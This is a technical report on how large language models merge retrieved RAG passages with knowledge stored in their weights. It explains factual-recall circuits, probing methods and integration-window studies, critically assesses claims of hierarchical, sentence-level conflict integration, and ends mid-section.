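# How Large Language Models Combine Retrieved Text with Stored Knowledge, from Layer to Layer

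## Retrieved context, stored knowledge and how hidden states are read

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Training encodes many facts in its weights, the billions of numbers that stay fixed once training ends. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program called the retriever fetches documents relevant to a user's question, and the system adds them to the prompt. The model can then draw on both the documents and its training to answer. Developers use RAG because weights go out of date and cover rare facts badly, and because replacing a document is far cheaper than retraining a model.

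Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, write the arrangement in one line:

$$\hat y \sim p_\theta(Y \mid I, q, S_q)$$

The answer $\hat y$ is sampled from a distribution that depends on an instruction $I$, a question $q$, the set of retrieved documents $S_q$, and the weights $\theta$. Researchers use different terms for the last two. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, distinguish parametric memory (in the weights), contextual memory (what the model computes from its prompt) and external memory (the document store). They complain that researchers disagree about whether a retrieved document is external or contextual. In this report, retrieved context is fetched text that has been placed in the prompt, a passage is one piece of that text, and parametric memory, or stored knowledge, is what the weights hold.

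When a retrieved passage and the model's weights support the same answer, researchers can't tell from the answer which one produced it. They therefore often create a knowledge conflict, in which the two support different answers, and look for where in the network one answer strengthens relative to the other.

### One prompt, layer by layer

*Circuit-Diff* (2026) takes its running example, moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome, from research on editing facts inside models. Suppose the retriever returns the passage "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome." The prompt contains this passage, then the question "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?", and ends with "Answer:". The model's weights favour Paris, but the passage supports Rome.

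The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). For the Eiffel Tower prompt, we can safely treat each word as one token. "Eiffel" and "Tower" are entity tokens, which belong to the name of the thing the question is about. The colon after "Answer" is the last prompt token.

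Each token starts as a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers that the model looks up in a table. A stack of layers then revises the vectors. Llama 3.1 8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers. The vector at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$ is the hidden state $h_i^{(\ell)}$, and every layer updates it by addition:

$$h_i^{(\ell)} = h_i^{(\ell-1)} + a_i^{(\ell)} + m_i^{(\ell)}$$

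Here $a$ is the output of the layer's attention and $m$ is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer). The running sum at one position is the residual stream. Layers only add to it, so layer 20 can still read what layer 3 wrote, unless a layer in between wrote something that cancels it.

Attention consists of several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head computes weights that add up to one over that position and the earlier ones. It takes the weighted average of their hidden states, multiplies it by a matrix of its own, and adds the result to the residual stream. When a head puts a large weight on some position, people say the current token attends to it. Heads are the only components that move information between positions, so "Rome" can affect the answer only if some head moves information from its position.

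An MLP layer works on one position at a time. Leaving out normalisation, it computes $m_i = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}(h_i + a_i)\big)$, where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. One common reading treats this as a lookup table, in which each row of $W_{\text{in}}$ responds to a pattern in the hidden state and the matching column of $W_{\text{out}}$ is what the layer adds when that pattern is present. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) illustrates this with Michael Jordan. Once the hidden state at "Jordan" represents the player rather than just a surname, it activates weights that add facts about him. The paper presents this as an idealisation, and real models spread such patterns over many neurons.

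After the final layer, the model turns the hidden state of the last prompt token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, including Rome and Paris. Nothing in the architecture marks the passage as retrieved, or as more trustworthy than the rest of the prompt. Its tokens go through the same attention heads and MLP layers as the question's.

### What the causal mask allows

Models of this kind generate text from left to right, and a causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones. Before an attention head turns its scores into weights, the mask adds $-\infty$ to the score of every later position, which makes those weights exactly zero. A hidden state therefore depends only on its own token and earlier ones.

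In a model where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, the word "Tower" in the passage "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" has the same hidden states at every layer as it would if the sentence ended in "Paris". The conflict cannot show up before the token "Rome". When the question follows the passage, the word "Tower" in the question can take in "Rome", but the passage's hidden states cannot depend on the question. If the question comes first, its "Tower" cannot take in "Rome", and only the passage's later tokens and whatever follows them can combine the question with the passage.

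In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave 21 models multiple-choice reading tests. The models averaged 69.26% accuracy when the text came before the question and options, but 54.54% when it came last, about what they scored with no text at all. Older models without a causal mask showed a gap of only 0.02 percentage points, but they differ in other ways too, so changes inside a single model provide better evidence. When Ok and Lee kept the text-first order but blocked attention from the options to the text, accuracy fell to 42.46%. They then used the text-last order and replaced the options' hidden states in the middle and later layers with those from the text-first order. This recovered 6.0 points of the nearly 15-point gap. The mask clearly contributes to the gap, though replacing these hidden states closed less than half of it.

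Experiments on entity tokens put the supplied passage first in the prompt. For example, *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) uses a template with the passage, then the entity, then the query.

### The standard account of factual recall

To see what a passage disturbs, one needs to know how a model recalls a fact without one. Most of the evidence comes from causal interventions, in which researchers change an internal activation, run the rest of the network as usual, and see whether the output changes. Ablation removes a component's output, patching replaces an activation with one from another run, and attention masking blocks attention between chosen positions, as Ok and Lee did with the options.

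Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the model should continue with "Seattle". They ran each prompt normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the entity's name, which usually ruins the answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its clean value. The indirect effect of that state is the probability it wins back for the right answer $o$:

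$$\text{IE} = P_{*,\,\text{clean } h_i^{(\ell)}}[o] - P_*[o]$$

where the star marks the noisy run. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the noise cost the right answer 18.6 percentage points of probability on average. Restoring the hidden state of the last entity token at layer 15 won back 8.7 of them. At that token, restoring MLP outputs won back up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last prompt token.

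So there is an early site at the entity and a late one at the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out what passes between them in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, using about 1,200 queries each for GPT-2 and GPT-J, a 28-layer open model. Their account, which has become the standard one, is as follows.

1. Early MLP layers enrich the last entity token with many facts about the entity. That token is the natural place for it, since the causal mask makes it the only one that can take in the whole name. Geva and colleagues translated its hidden state into vocabulary tokens and checked the top 50 against Wikipedia text about the entity. In the upper layers close to half matched. Cancelling the early MLP updates cut this share by about 88%; cancelling attention cut it by less than 30%.
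2. Information about the relation (owned by, located in) moves to the last prompt token. Blocking this flow lowered the probability of the answer by 35–45%.
3. In somewhat later layers, attention heads at the last prompt token pull the matching attribute out of the entity token. Blocking attention to the entity in these layers lowered the probability by up to 60%.

The heads in step 3 select the right attribute as well as carrying it. On average, that attribute ranked about 1,000th among tokens when they were scored from the entity's hidden state, but it ranked first in the output of the attention layer that extracted it. Such an extraction occurred in 68.2% of GPT-2's queries, so this account doesn't explain the other 31.8%.

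So when a model is asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, without a retrieved passage, it should add Paris to the hidden state at "Tower", along with much other information. It should then read Paris from that hidden state once the last prompt token represents the request for a city.

Later work has kept this outline, which *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls canonical, but has complicated nearly every part of it. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) found that some heads extract facts from the entity regardless of the question, while others respond to the relation and promote many plausible answers at once, such as a range of cities. The correct answer ranks highest because these contributions add up. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) confirmed the role of early MLP layers in GPT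 and Llama models, but found that early attention contributes more in Alibaba's Qwen models. Their tests gave mixed results, since restoring early attention in Qwen had a large effect but severing it had little. They base their conclusion partly on a stronger intervention that zeroed the outputs.

In the most recent of these revisions, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) froze the entity's hidden state at one layer and copied it into all later layers. The earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly was, on average, layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Reaching that state required several layers, but often not all the layers up to that point. For about four in five facts, they also found a different, deeper set of layers that worked. They do not know whether models use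 these backup routes in ordinary operation. Even so, because the routes exist, an ablation that has no effect is weak evidence that the model wasn't using the ablated layer.

Text in the prompt can also change which fact the model should recall. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied prompts in which the correct answer depends on a named year. In four open models, information about the year reached the last prompt token both directly and through the last entity token, which came to represent the entity as of that year. The effects of the two routes added up, and the models used both for most queries. A passage about Rome could affect the answer by the same two routes.

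### Probes, projections and distances

Interventions are laborious, and many studies simply read hidden states instead. The usual instrument is the linear probe, which Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced for image networks:

$$f_\ell(h) = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

The experimenter collects hidden states from layer $\ell$, labels each by whether the passage conflicts or agrees with stored knowledge, and trains only $W$ and $b$ to predict the label, leaving the model unchanged. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points at once. High accuracy on new examples means that a flat boundary in the space of hidden states separates the two classes. The layer therefore encodes the distinction, but the model may not use it.

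Principal component analysis (PCA) and t-SNE are two common methods for plotting hidden states in two dimensions. PCA finds the two perpendicular directions along which the states vary most and plots each state by its coordinates on them, $z = V_2^{\top}(h - \bar h)$, where $\bar h$ is the average state and the columns of $V_2$ are the two directions. It discards everything else, so groups that differ only along other directions will overlap in the plot. t-SNE, which has no fixed directions, turns distances between the original points into neighbour probabilities $P_{ij}$, does the same for the plotted points to get $Q_{ij}$, and moves the plotted points to make $\sum_{i \neq j} P_{ij}\log(P_{ij}/Q_{ij})$ small.

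The gaps between clusters in a t-SNE plot are weak evidence of how separated the underlying data are. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, proved that for any clustered dataset there is another, with clusters as weakly separated as one likes, that yields exactly the same t-SNE plots. This is because adding one constant to all the squared distances between points leaves the method's output unchanged. So a t-SNE plot in which conflicting and agreeing passages form two separate clusters does not show how far apart their hidden states are.

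For comparing outputs rather than hidden states, a standard choice is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac12 \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac12 \sum_x Q(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$$

Suppose the model gives Rome 0.9 and Paris 0.1 when the prompt is intact, and 0.5 each after an experimenter blocks some attention to the passage. The midpoint $M$ is (0.7, 0.3). The intact distribution contributes $0.9\ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.3) \approx 0.226 - 0.110 = 0.116$. The other contributes $0.5\ln(0.5/0.7) + 0.5\ln(0.5/0.3) \approx -0.168 + 0.255 = 0.087$. Their average is about 0.10 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Identical distributions score 0 and distributions with no overlap score $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Lowering Rome's probability from 0.9 to 0.5 therefore produces only about 15% of the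 maximum score, so a divergence that looks small can still matter a good deal.

### Where a sentence is, in a network of tokens

The network has a hidden state for each token but none for a sentence or passage as a whole, so a "sentence-level representation" has to be built from token states. There are three common ways to do this.

A simple way to represent a span is to average its hidden states, $\bar h_S^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} h_i^{(\ell)}$. This gives a sentence vector at any depth, even at the input to the first layer, where no token has yet received information from its neighbours. A probe that can read something from this vector therefore does not show that the network has combined information across the sentence's tokens, because the probe may be using only a bag of words.

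One can read the hidden state of the span's last token, such as the full stop after "Rome". The causal mask lets that token attend to the whole sentence, so the network itself has gathered whatever information about the sentence the hidden state contains. The token can also attend to everything earlier, so in a long passage the hidden state at the full stop of the fifth sentence may also contain information about the first four.

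One can also read the hidden state of the last prompt token, as Yeh and Li do, because the model's output distribution comes directly from it. That token can attend to the passage, the question and the instruction, so a change in its hidden state is hard to attribute to any one sentence.

These vectors answer different questions, and two studies that both report a "sentence-level" or "passage-level" finding may have measured quite different things.

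### Three claims under test

*Probing Latent Knowledge Conflict for Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) explicitly states the idea that models build up from small units of context to large ones. Its abstract reports that "knowledge integration occurs hierarchically" and that conflicts appear as latent signals at the sentence level. "Hierarchically" can have more than one meaning, so it helps to separate three claims that could be true or false independently.

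The growing-span claim is that deeper layers combine longer stretches of text, from words to sentences to passages. It applies to reading in general, whether or not the text conflicts with stored knowledge. Testing it means measuring the integration window, the stretch of earlier text that still affects a given hidden state or prediction. A window that lengthens steadily with depth would support the claim. Early layers that already respond to distant sentences would count against it, as would a window that stops growing or shrinks halfway through the layers. The architecture alone doesn't settle whether the window grows, because an attention head in the first layer can attend to any earlier token in the prompt.

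The merging-order claim is that the model reconciles context with parametric memory first for tokens, then for sentences, then for passages. This is a much stronger claim than that successive layers read longer stretches of text, because a model could do that and still settle Rome against Paris in a single step at the last prompt token. Supporting the merging-order claim would require conflict cases in which interventions take effect in the stated order, with the passage changing what the model recalls at "Tower" in early layers, sentence-level states mattering later, and competition between whole passages mattering later still. Evidence that these steps happen over the same layers or in a different order, or that information from the passage reaches the answer without passing through sentence-level states, would count against it.

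The remaining claim, the sentence-unit claim, is that probes can detect conflict with parametric memory best from the representation of a whole sentence. A fair test trains the same kind of probe on token, sentence and passage vectors from the same layers and examples. The claim holds if the probe is more accurate on sentence vectors than on the others, including those for the single token "Rome" and the last prompt token. A study that probes only sentence vectors cannot settle this, however accurate its probe is.

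## The claim of hierarchical integration: the CLEAR and ProbeRAG probes

In October 2025, Linfeng Gao of Xiamen University and eight co-authors posted *Probing Latent Knowledge Conflict for Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which states the hierarchical claim outright. Its abstract lists three findings: models integrate knowledge hierarchically, conflicts produce signals at the sentence level, and models often amplify irrelevant context when it agrees with their stored knowledge. Based on these findings, the paper proposes CLEAR, a method that looks for retrieved sentences that contradict stored knowledge and trains the model to attend to them more. The paper has changed considerably since it was first posted.

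The version published in July 2026 has a new title, *Beyond Black-Box Interventions*, and a partly new list of authors. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the method ProbeRAG, and their abstract no longer mentions hierarchical integration. It reports instead that conflicting and aligned knowledge are linearly separable in the model's hidden states, and that noise in the context raises the entropy of those states. The omission doesn't necessarily mean they have withdrawn the claim. The 2025 wording is still the plainest statement of the idea that models merge context in stages, so the evidence given for it is worth checking.

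### What the first version measured

The body of *Probing Latent Knowledge Conflict for Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation* is more specific than the abstract. It gives the order of integration as token, then sentence, then passage. It places the "critical failure" at the sentence level, in intermediate layers, where the model reconciles what it reads with what it has stored. Taken at face value, this account includes the growing-span, merging-order and sentence-unit claims.

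For each question, the researchers extracted the model's own knowledge as a statement and had another language model write a statement contradicting it. In the Eiffel Tower case, these would be "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". They ran each statement through the model separately, took hidden states from the final layer, and plotted them with t-SNE, using about 700 samples and six models. In the plots, statements that matched the model's knowledge and statements that contradicted it formed distinct clusters.

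The plots support the claim that a model that reads a statement, with no question attached, ends up in a different state depending on whether the statement fits its stored knowledge. How different is hard to say, since t-SNE exaggerates the gaps between clusters. The plots do not show integration happening in stages. The text introduces them as an analysis of the middle layers, but the hidden states came from the final layer, so they cannot place a failure in intermediate layers. Every point is a whole statement, so the plots cannot compare statements with smaller or larger units of text. The paper asserts that lower layers capture tokens while deeper ones capture sentences and passages, but it supports this only with an analogy to image-recognition networks and reports no measurement. The later versions report no comparison of tokens, sentences and passages either.

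The sentence may also be the wrong unit here. If the two statements in a pair differ only in their last word, the causal mask makes their hidden states identical until the first token that differs. A probe on that token might do just as well as a probe on the sentence. This is harder to judge because the first version doesn't specify whether its vector for a statement is the hidden state of the last token or an average over all tokens.

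The finding about irrelevant context has even less support. Adding passages that resembled the question but didn't bear on it lowered accuracy by more than 10% in all three models tested. Changing entities in the context to create conflicts lowered it by 31% in Llama 3.1 8B and 24% in Mistral 7B. Testing a claim about amplification would require varying whether the irrelevant text agrees with stored knowledge, and neither experiment did this. The paper does give one example, in which a model given the statement that ibuprofen is a common painkiller concludes that it is suitable for pregnant women.

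### Does the divergence grow with depth?

The 2026 revision adds a measurement at several depths. Gao and colleagues computed how far the hidden states of aligned and conflicting statements diverge at a series of layers in Qwen models of four sizes, and they describe a "clear trend" across layers. In the 8B model, the values from the shallowest layer to the deepest are:

$$0.324,\quad 0.545,\quad 0.232,\quad 0.474,\quad 0.655$$

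The deepest value is the highest, but the rise isn't steady. Divergence goes up by 0.221, drops by 0.313 to its lowest point in the middle of the series, and then climbs again. One way to put a number on this is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when values rise at every step and −1 when they fall at every step. The five values have ranks 2, 4, 1, 3 and 5. With $d_i$ as the difference between a value's position and its rank,

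$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \cdot 10}{5 \cdot 24} = 0.5$$

A random ordering of five values would give a correlation at least this high 22.5% of the time (27 of the 120 possible orderings). The 8B row is therefore compatible with a real rising trend, but is weak evidence for one on its own.

The table lines layers up by number rather than by relative depth, which makes the four model sizes harder to compare. Layer 20 is 71% of the way through a 28-layer model but 56% of the way through a 36-layer one. If the same process takes up a fixed share of the layers in every model, comparing by layer number will obscure it or make it seem to shift with model size.

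Even if the divergence did rise smoothly in all four models, this would show that aligned and conflicting statements become easier to tell apart with depth, but not that the model combines tokens first and sentences later, because the unit measured is a statement at every layer. The same curve could arise if one layer registered the conflict at the token "Rome" and the layers above made the difference larger.

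A linear probe can establish the claim of linear separability, but only through its accuracy on examples it hasn't seen. Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, enough for a flat boundary to separate any 700 points in general position, however they are labeled, so separating the sample is no evidence for the claim. A t-SNE plot can't establish it either, because t-SNE distorts the space nonlinearly, and neither can a multilayer probe, because it can learn a curved boundary.

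### A probe for single statements

Those accuracies come from the probe in *Probing Latent Knowledge Conflict for Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a small neural network with three fully connected layers. It takes the language model's final-layer hidden state for one statement and predicts whether the statement conflicts with what the model has stored. The researchers trained it for 10 epochs on 1,000 examples from MQuAKE, a dataset of facts and altered versions of them, made for research on editing facts inside models.

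With Llama 3.1 8B, the probe reaches 97.26% accuracy on MQuAKE, the dataset it was trained on, and between 82% and 88% on three other benchmarks. Those accuracies are well above chance, but the error rate is four to seven times as high as on MQuAKE, so some of what the probe learned must be specific to that dataset.

In labeling the training data, the researchers also assume that every altered fact conflicts with the model's stored knowledge. If a model never learned where a minor footballer was born, an altered birthplace contradicts nothing in its weights, but the researchers still label it as a conflict. The probe could then be learning something closer to "this statement is false" or "this statement ends in an unlikely word" than to "this statement contradicts a stored fact". These three properties nearly coincide for famous facts but differ for obscure ones.

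A worked example in the paper suggests this. The question is what will most likely result from testing different building designs for earthquakes, and the doctored context gives faster construction as the main benefit. The probe correctly flags the statement that speed of construction is a dominant benefit. It also flags the statement that efficient techniques can shorten building times by up to 30%, though it's hard to see which stored fact that contradicts. It doesn't flag the statement that optimising construction speed guarantees resilience, which seems more likely to contradict stored knowledge. One example proves little, but here the probe seems to respond at least as much to odd statements as to contradictions.

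The main limitation is that CLEAR probes one statement at a time. It first uses an OpenAI model to break the retrieved context into minimal facts. For example, a sentence describing Riyad Mahrez as a footballer of Algerian descent who plays for Leicester City and Algeria becomes three statements. CLEAR then ranks the statements by similarity to the question, keeps the top ten, and runs each through the frozen model alone. When CLEAR probes the hidden state, the prompt contains no question or other passages, and the model isn't producing an answer.

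So the probe tests whether a statement agrees with memory, not where the model combines a passage with memory while answering. Its output would be the same even if the model later ignored the statement. The method also creates the sentence-level unit. A language model wrote these statements so that each would hold exactly one fact. Since facts are what can conflict with memory, dividing the text this way more or less guaranteed that conflict would be found at the sentence level.

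### What the probe adds to the method

The probe is clearly useful for getting models to follow their context. CLEAR wraps each flagged statement in special tags and then fine-tunes the model with an extra loss that rewards attention to the tagged tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P}(1-\alpha_{ij})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting text, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$, and $P$ contains the pairs in which $j$ belongs to a flagged statement. On the ConFiQA benchmark questions whose contexts contain several false facts, Llama 3.1 8B without any special method gave the answer supported by the context 22.5% of the time. CANOE, the strongest competing method, raised this to 74.2%, and CLEAR raised it to 87.7%.

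The ablations remove one component at a time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the percentages of exactly matching answers are:

| Version | FaithEval | ConFiQA, several conflicts | ConFiQA, simple questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLEAR | 64.4 | 87.7 | 91.7 | 53.3 |
| Without splitting and pruning the context | 48.4 | 79.4 | 87.5 | 45.0 |
| Without conflict detection | 47.6 | 79.3 | 86.4 | 44.1 |
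| Without the attention loss | 50.9 | 80.4 | 86.4 | 40.2 |

The table gives little support to the paper's conclusion that conflict detection matters most. Removing detection lowers the score by about a point more than removing pruning does, and on SQuAD the attention loss matters more than either. Removing detection also disables the attention loss, which acts only on flagged statements. The bottom two rows give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in whether the model sees the tags. The tags change the score by +3.3, +1.1, 0 and −3.9 points. In this experiment, knowing which statements conflict helped mainly when the researchers also trained the model to attend to them.

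An ablation in the 2026 version suggests a larger role for the tags. Gao and colleagues report that prompting an ordinary model with tagged context raised exact matches from 38.1% to 55.4%, and that removing the tags from ProbeRAG lowered them from 85.9% to 71.4%. They also compare the probe's accuracy with the quality of the answers. One would expect these to be correlated, since the probe decides which statements receive tags. But such a correlation is a property of the whole pipeline, in which an outside classifier reads a hidden state and edits the prompt. It does not show whether the model uses the same signal on its own.

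The attention results are a reason for caution about using attention as a measure of influence. In Llama 3.1 8B, raising the weight of the attention loss from 0 to 0.5 raised attention to the conflicting text from 0.02 to 0.44. Accuracy rose from 55.2% to a peak of 64.4% at a weight of 0.1, then fell to 48.2% at 0.5 and 20.1% at 0.7. The researchers think that too much attention to the conflict crowds out the question and the rest of the context. They may be right, but if this weight is the $\lambda$ in the formula, as it appears to be, raising it also reduces the weight on predicting text correctly, and that alone could make the answers worse.

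### Probes that read the model as it answers

Studying how a model merges a passage with its stored knowledge requires reading its hidden states while it processes both the passage and the question. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) did this a year before CLEAR, in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*. They first recorded the model's answer to each question without a passage, then repeated the question with a passage that either supported or contradicted that answer. At every layer, they trained a logistic regression on the hidden state of the last prompt token to tell the two cases apart, and tested it on questions not used in training.

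In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, the probe's accuracy was at chance in the early layers. It began to rise around layer 8, peaked at about 90% around layer 14, and then declined slightly. Llama 2 7B peaked at layers 13 to 14 on three datasets. After the peak, probes on the separate outputs of the attention and MLP layers did much worse than probes on the hidden state itself. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the later layers add no information about the conflict, and that the residual stream only carries forward what is already there. Their follow-up, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), interprets its own probe results the same way.

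Zhao and colleagues used another probe, on the conflict cases only, to predict which source the answer would follow. Its performance rose until about layers 16 to 17. They infer that the model detects the conflict before it chooses a source. They also found that from about layer 20 to layer 30, the hidden states were more skewed, with a few large values dominating, when the model went on to follow the passage.

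Detecting a conflict and then choosing a side is a different sequence from merging tokens, then sentences, then passages. Both probes read the last prompt token, where information from the whole prompt can already have arrived. The peaks are also only two or three layers apart, and a probe can peak later because its task is harder. The early layers are still informative, because if the conflict can't be read at the last prompt token before about layer 8, either it hasn't formed anywhere yet or it is at earlier tokens and hasn't moved to the last one. A probe at one position can't distinguish these possibilities, and the claim about merging order depends on which is true.

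In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) probed Llama 3 models of three sizes at the first generated token for whether the response drew on stored knowledge or on a contradicting statement in the prompt. On questions about capital cities and Olympic winners, probe accuracy tended to improve all the way up the layers, without the mid-depth peak that Zhao and colleagues saw. Both results could hold, because which source the model used is a different property from whether a conflict exists, and the model has largely selected a source by the first generated token.

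Bae and colleagues also tried their question-answering probes on a programming task, in which the prompt might state that a Python function the model normally uses is deprecated. Accuracy stayed close to 50% at most layers, with statistically significant peaks at some layers of each model. The highest peak, 80.65%, came between layers 18 and 21 of the 8B model. A probe can apparently do well within one kind of task by using features specific to that task. This makes the 82–88% that the MQuAKE-trained probe reached on other benchmarks more impressive, although those benchmarks, like MQuAKE, consist of short factual questions and statements.

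### Tokens against spans

The closest thing to a test of the sentence-unit claim is a study of models that handle images as well as text. *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 7,500 long chains of reasoning from three models. Each input created a conflict between two of three sources: the image, the prompt text, and stored knowledge. For conflicts between text and stored knowledge, the researchers took questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and listed wrong answers in the prompt. GPT-5 then marked the parts of the models' reasoning where a conflict appeared. The researchers trained a probe to classify each generated token from its hidden state.

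In the two 7B models, which have 28 layers, the probe's accuracy was highest between layers 15 and 22 and declined towards the end. In the 11B model it stayed high as far as layer 39. Tang and colleagues describe this as a consistent pattern, with peaks at about 70–80% of total depth. That holds for layer 20 of 28 (71%). But they give the 11B model 40 layers, so its peak at layer 39 is at 97.5% of its depth, not the 78% they list. Accuracy was therefore highest in the upper middle of the network in only two of the three models, and both derive from the same base model.

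They also scored the probe in three ways: on all tokens, on the tokens inside marked spans, and on whole spans, giving each span the highest score of any of its tokens. The measure was the area under the ROC curve, which is 50% for guessing and 100% for perfect separation. For conflicts between text and stored knowledge, the linear probe scored:

| Model | All tokens | Tokens inside spans | Highest token per span |
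|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision 7B | 92.0% | 90.8% | 98.6% |
| Ocean-R1 7B | 94.2% | 90.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2V 11B | 96.9% | 90.2% | 98.4% |

Pooling over a span clearly beats single tokens, but the way the pooling works suggests that this gain doesn't support the idea that conflict is represented in larger units. The pooling keeps the highest token score and discards the rest, so it doesn't combine the tokens' hidden states into a representation of the span. Tang and colleagues explain the gain by saying that the signal concentrates at "pivot" tokens, such as the word at which the model commits to an incorrect claim. The other tokens in the span carry little signal, so scoring them one by one lowers the average. If conflict were spread across a sentence-level representation, averaging the hidden states should work well and a single token should not be enough, but the study doesn't report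 that comparison for spans.

In any case, the spans are shorter than sentences. GPT-5 is told to mark the shortest stretch of text that expresses a claim, preferably a word or short phrase, and the conflicts marked in the 7B models' output average about five tokens. The spans also occur in text the model writes after reading the prompt, whereas the sentence-unit claim is about sentences in a retrieved passage.

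Their abstract does use the word "hierarchical", but for a hierarchy that runs from single tokens to the complete response. The researchers counted token-level detections over a whole chain of reasoning and used the most common type to identify which kind of conflict the input contained. They did this counting themselves, with detections from one fixed layer. In two of the models, the method correctly identified every conflict between text and stored knowledge. That perfect score may be partly due to the data, since every conflict of that type came from the same source and used the same prompt template, so a probe that recognised the template would score just as well.

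## How far back each layer reads: words, sentences and longer stretches

Researchers can test the growing-span claim on ordinary text, without retrieval or conflict. *Large language models transition from integrating across position-yoked, exponential windows* (Skrill and Norman-Haignere, 2023) reports the most direct test, which measured how far a single word's influence reaches in each layer of GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 124 million weights. The model is tiny by current standards, but the method works at any size, and Skrill and Norman-Haignere repeated the main measurements on two other models.

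### Swapping one word

1. They took 600-word stretches of the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English, and removed punctuation and capital letters.
2. They replaced one word with one of the five likeliest alternatives for that position, according to a second language model.
3. They ran both versions and recorded every unit (one coordinate of a layer's output) at every position. Because of the causal mask, the two runs agree exactly before the swapped word.
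4. They took the absolute difference between the runs at each distance $\Delta$ after the swap, and averaged over many texts and swaps.

If $a_i[j]$ is a unit's activation at position $j$ of text $i$, and $a_i^{k*}[j]$ is its activation after a swap of word $k$, the integration window is

$$\theta[\Delta] = \frac{1}{IK}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|a_i[k+\Delta]-a_i^{k*}[k+\Delta]\big|, \qquad \theta_{\text{norm}}[\Delta]=\frac{\theta[\Delta]}{\theta[0]}$$

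A value of 0.05 at $\Delta = 10$ means that swapping a word changes the unit 5% as much ten words later as at the swapped word.

Skrill and Norman-Haignere then fitted seven kinds of curve to these windows. A mixture of a power law and an exponential did best in every layer:

$$\theta_{\text{norm}}[\Delta] \approx c\,(\Delta+1)^{-a} + (1-c)\,e^{-b\Delta}$$

The exponential part loses the same fraction with every additional word, so it soon becomes negligible. The power-law part loses roughly the same fraction each time the distance doubles, so it has a long tail and no natural end. The weight $c$ sets the balance between them. In GPT-2, the median values across units were:

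| Parameter | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|
| $c$, weight of the power law | 0.108 (layer 1) | 0.274 (layer 11) |
| $a$, decay of the power law | 1.022 (layer 3) | 0.512 (layer 12) |
| $b$, decay of the exponential | 4.386 (layer 2) | 0.697 (layer 6) |

All three changes lengthen the window. After one word, the exponential part falls to about 1% of its starting value with $b = 4.386$, but only to about half with $b = 0.697$. The transition is only partial, since $c$ stays near a quarter even in late layers. But in the last layer, the power law accounts for about 20 times as much of the window's total area as the exponential does, because its tail is so heavy.

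LLaMA, a much larger model, also had longer windows in later layers. Changes in the weight $c$ accounted for most of this lengthening, while the two decay rates changed little. RoBERTa, which has no causal mask, showed a similar lengthening in both directions.

The control is a GPT-2 with random weights. Its windows were flat in every layer, apart from a spike at the swapped word, which probably comes from the residual stream carrying that word's own embedding upwards. Training therefore reduces the influence of most of the text the network could use, especially in the early layers, rather than extending how far back it reaches. This rules out the explanation that windows grow simply because the layers are stacked.

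### Windows that follow sentences

A window that lengthens with depth could depend only on distance, which Skrill and Norman-Haignere call position-yoked, or it could shrink and stretch to fit sentences, which they call structure-yoked. To tell these apart, they joined five 12-word sentences into a 60-word sequence, again without punctuation or capitals. They used only single-token words and matched the average size of the swaps across positions.

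Let $\Theta[j,k]$ be the average change at position $j$ after a swap at position $k$. The measure compares swaps at neighbouring positions over the same distances $d$:

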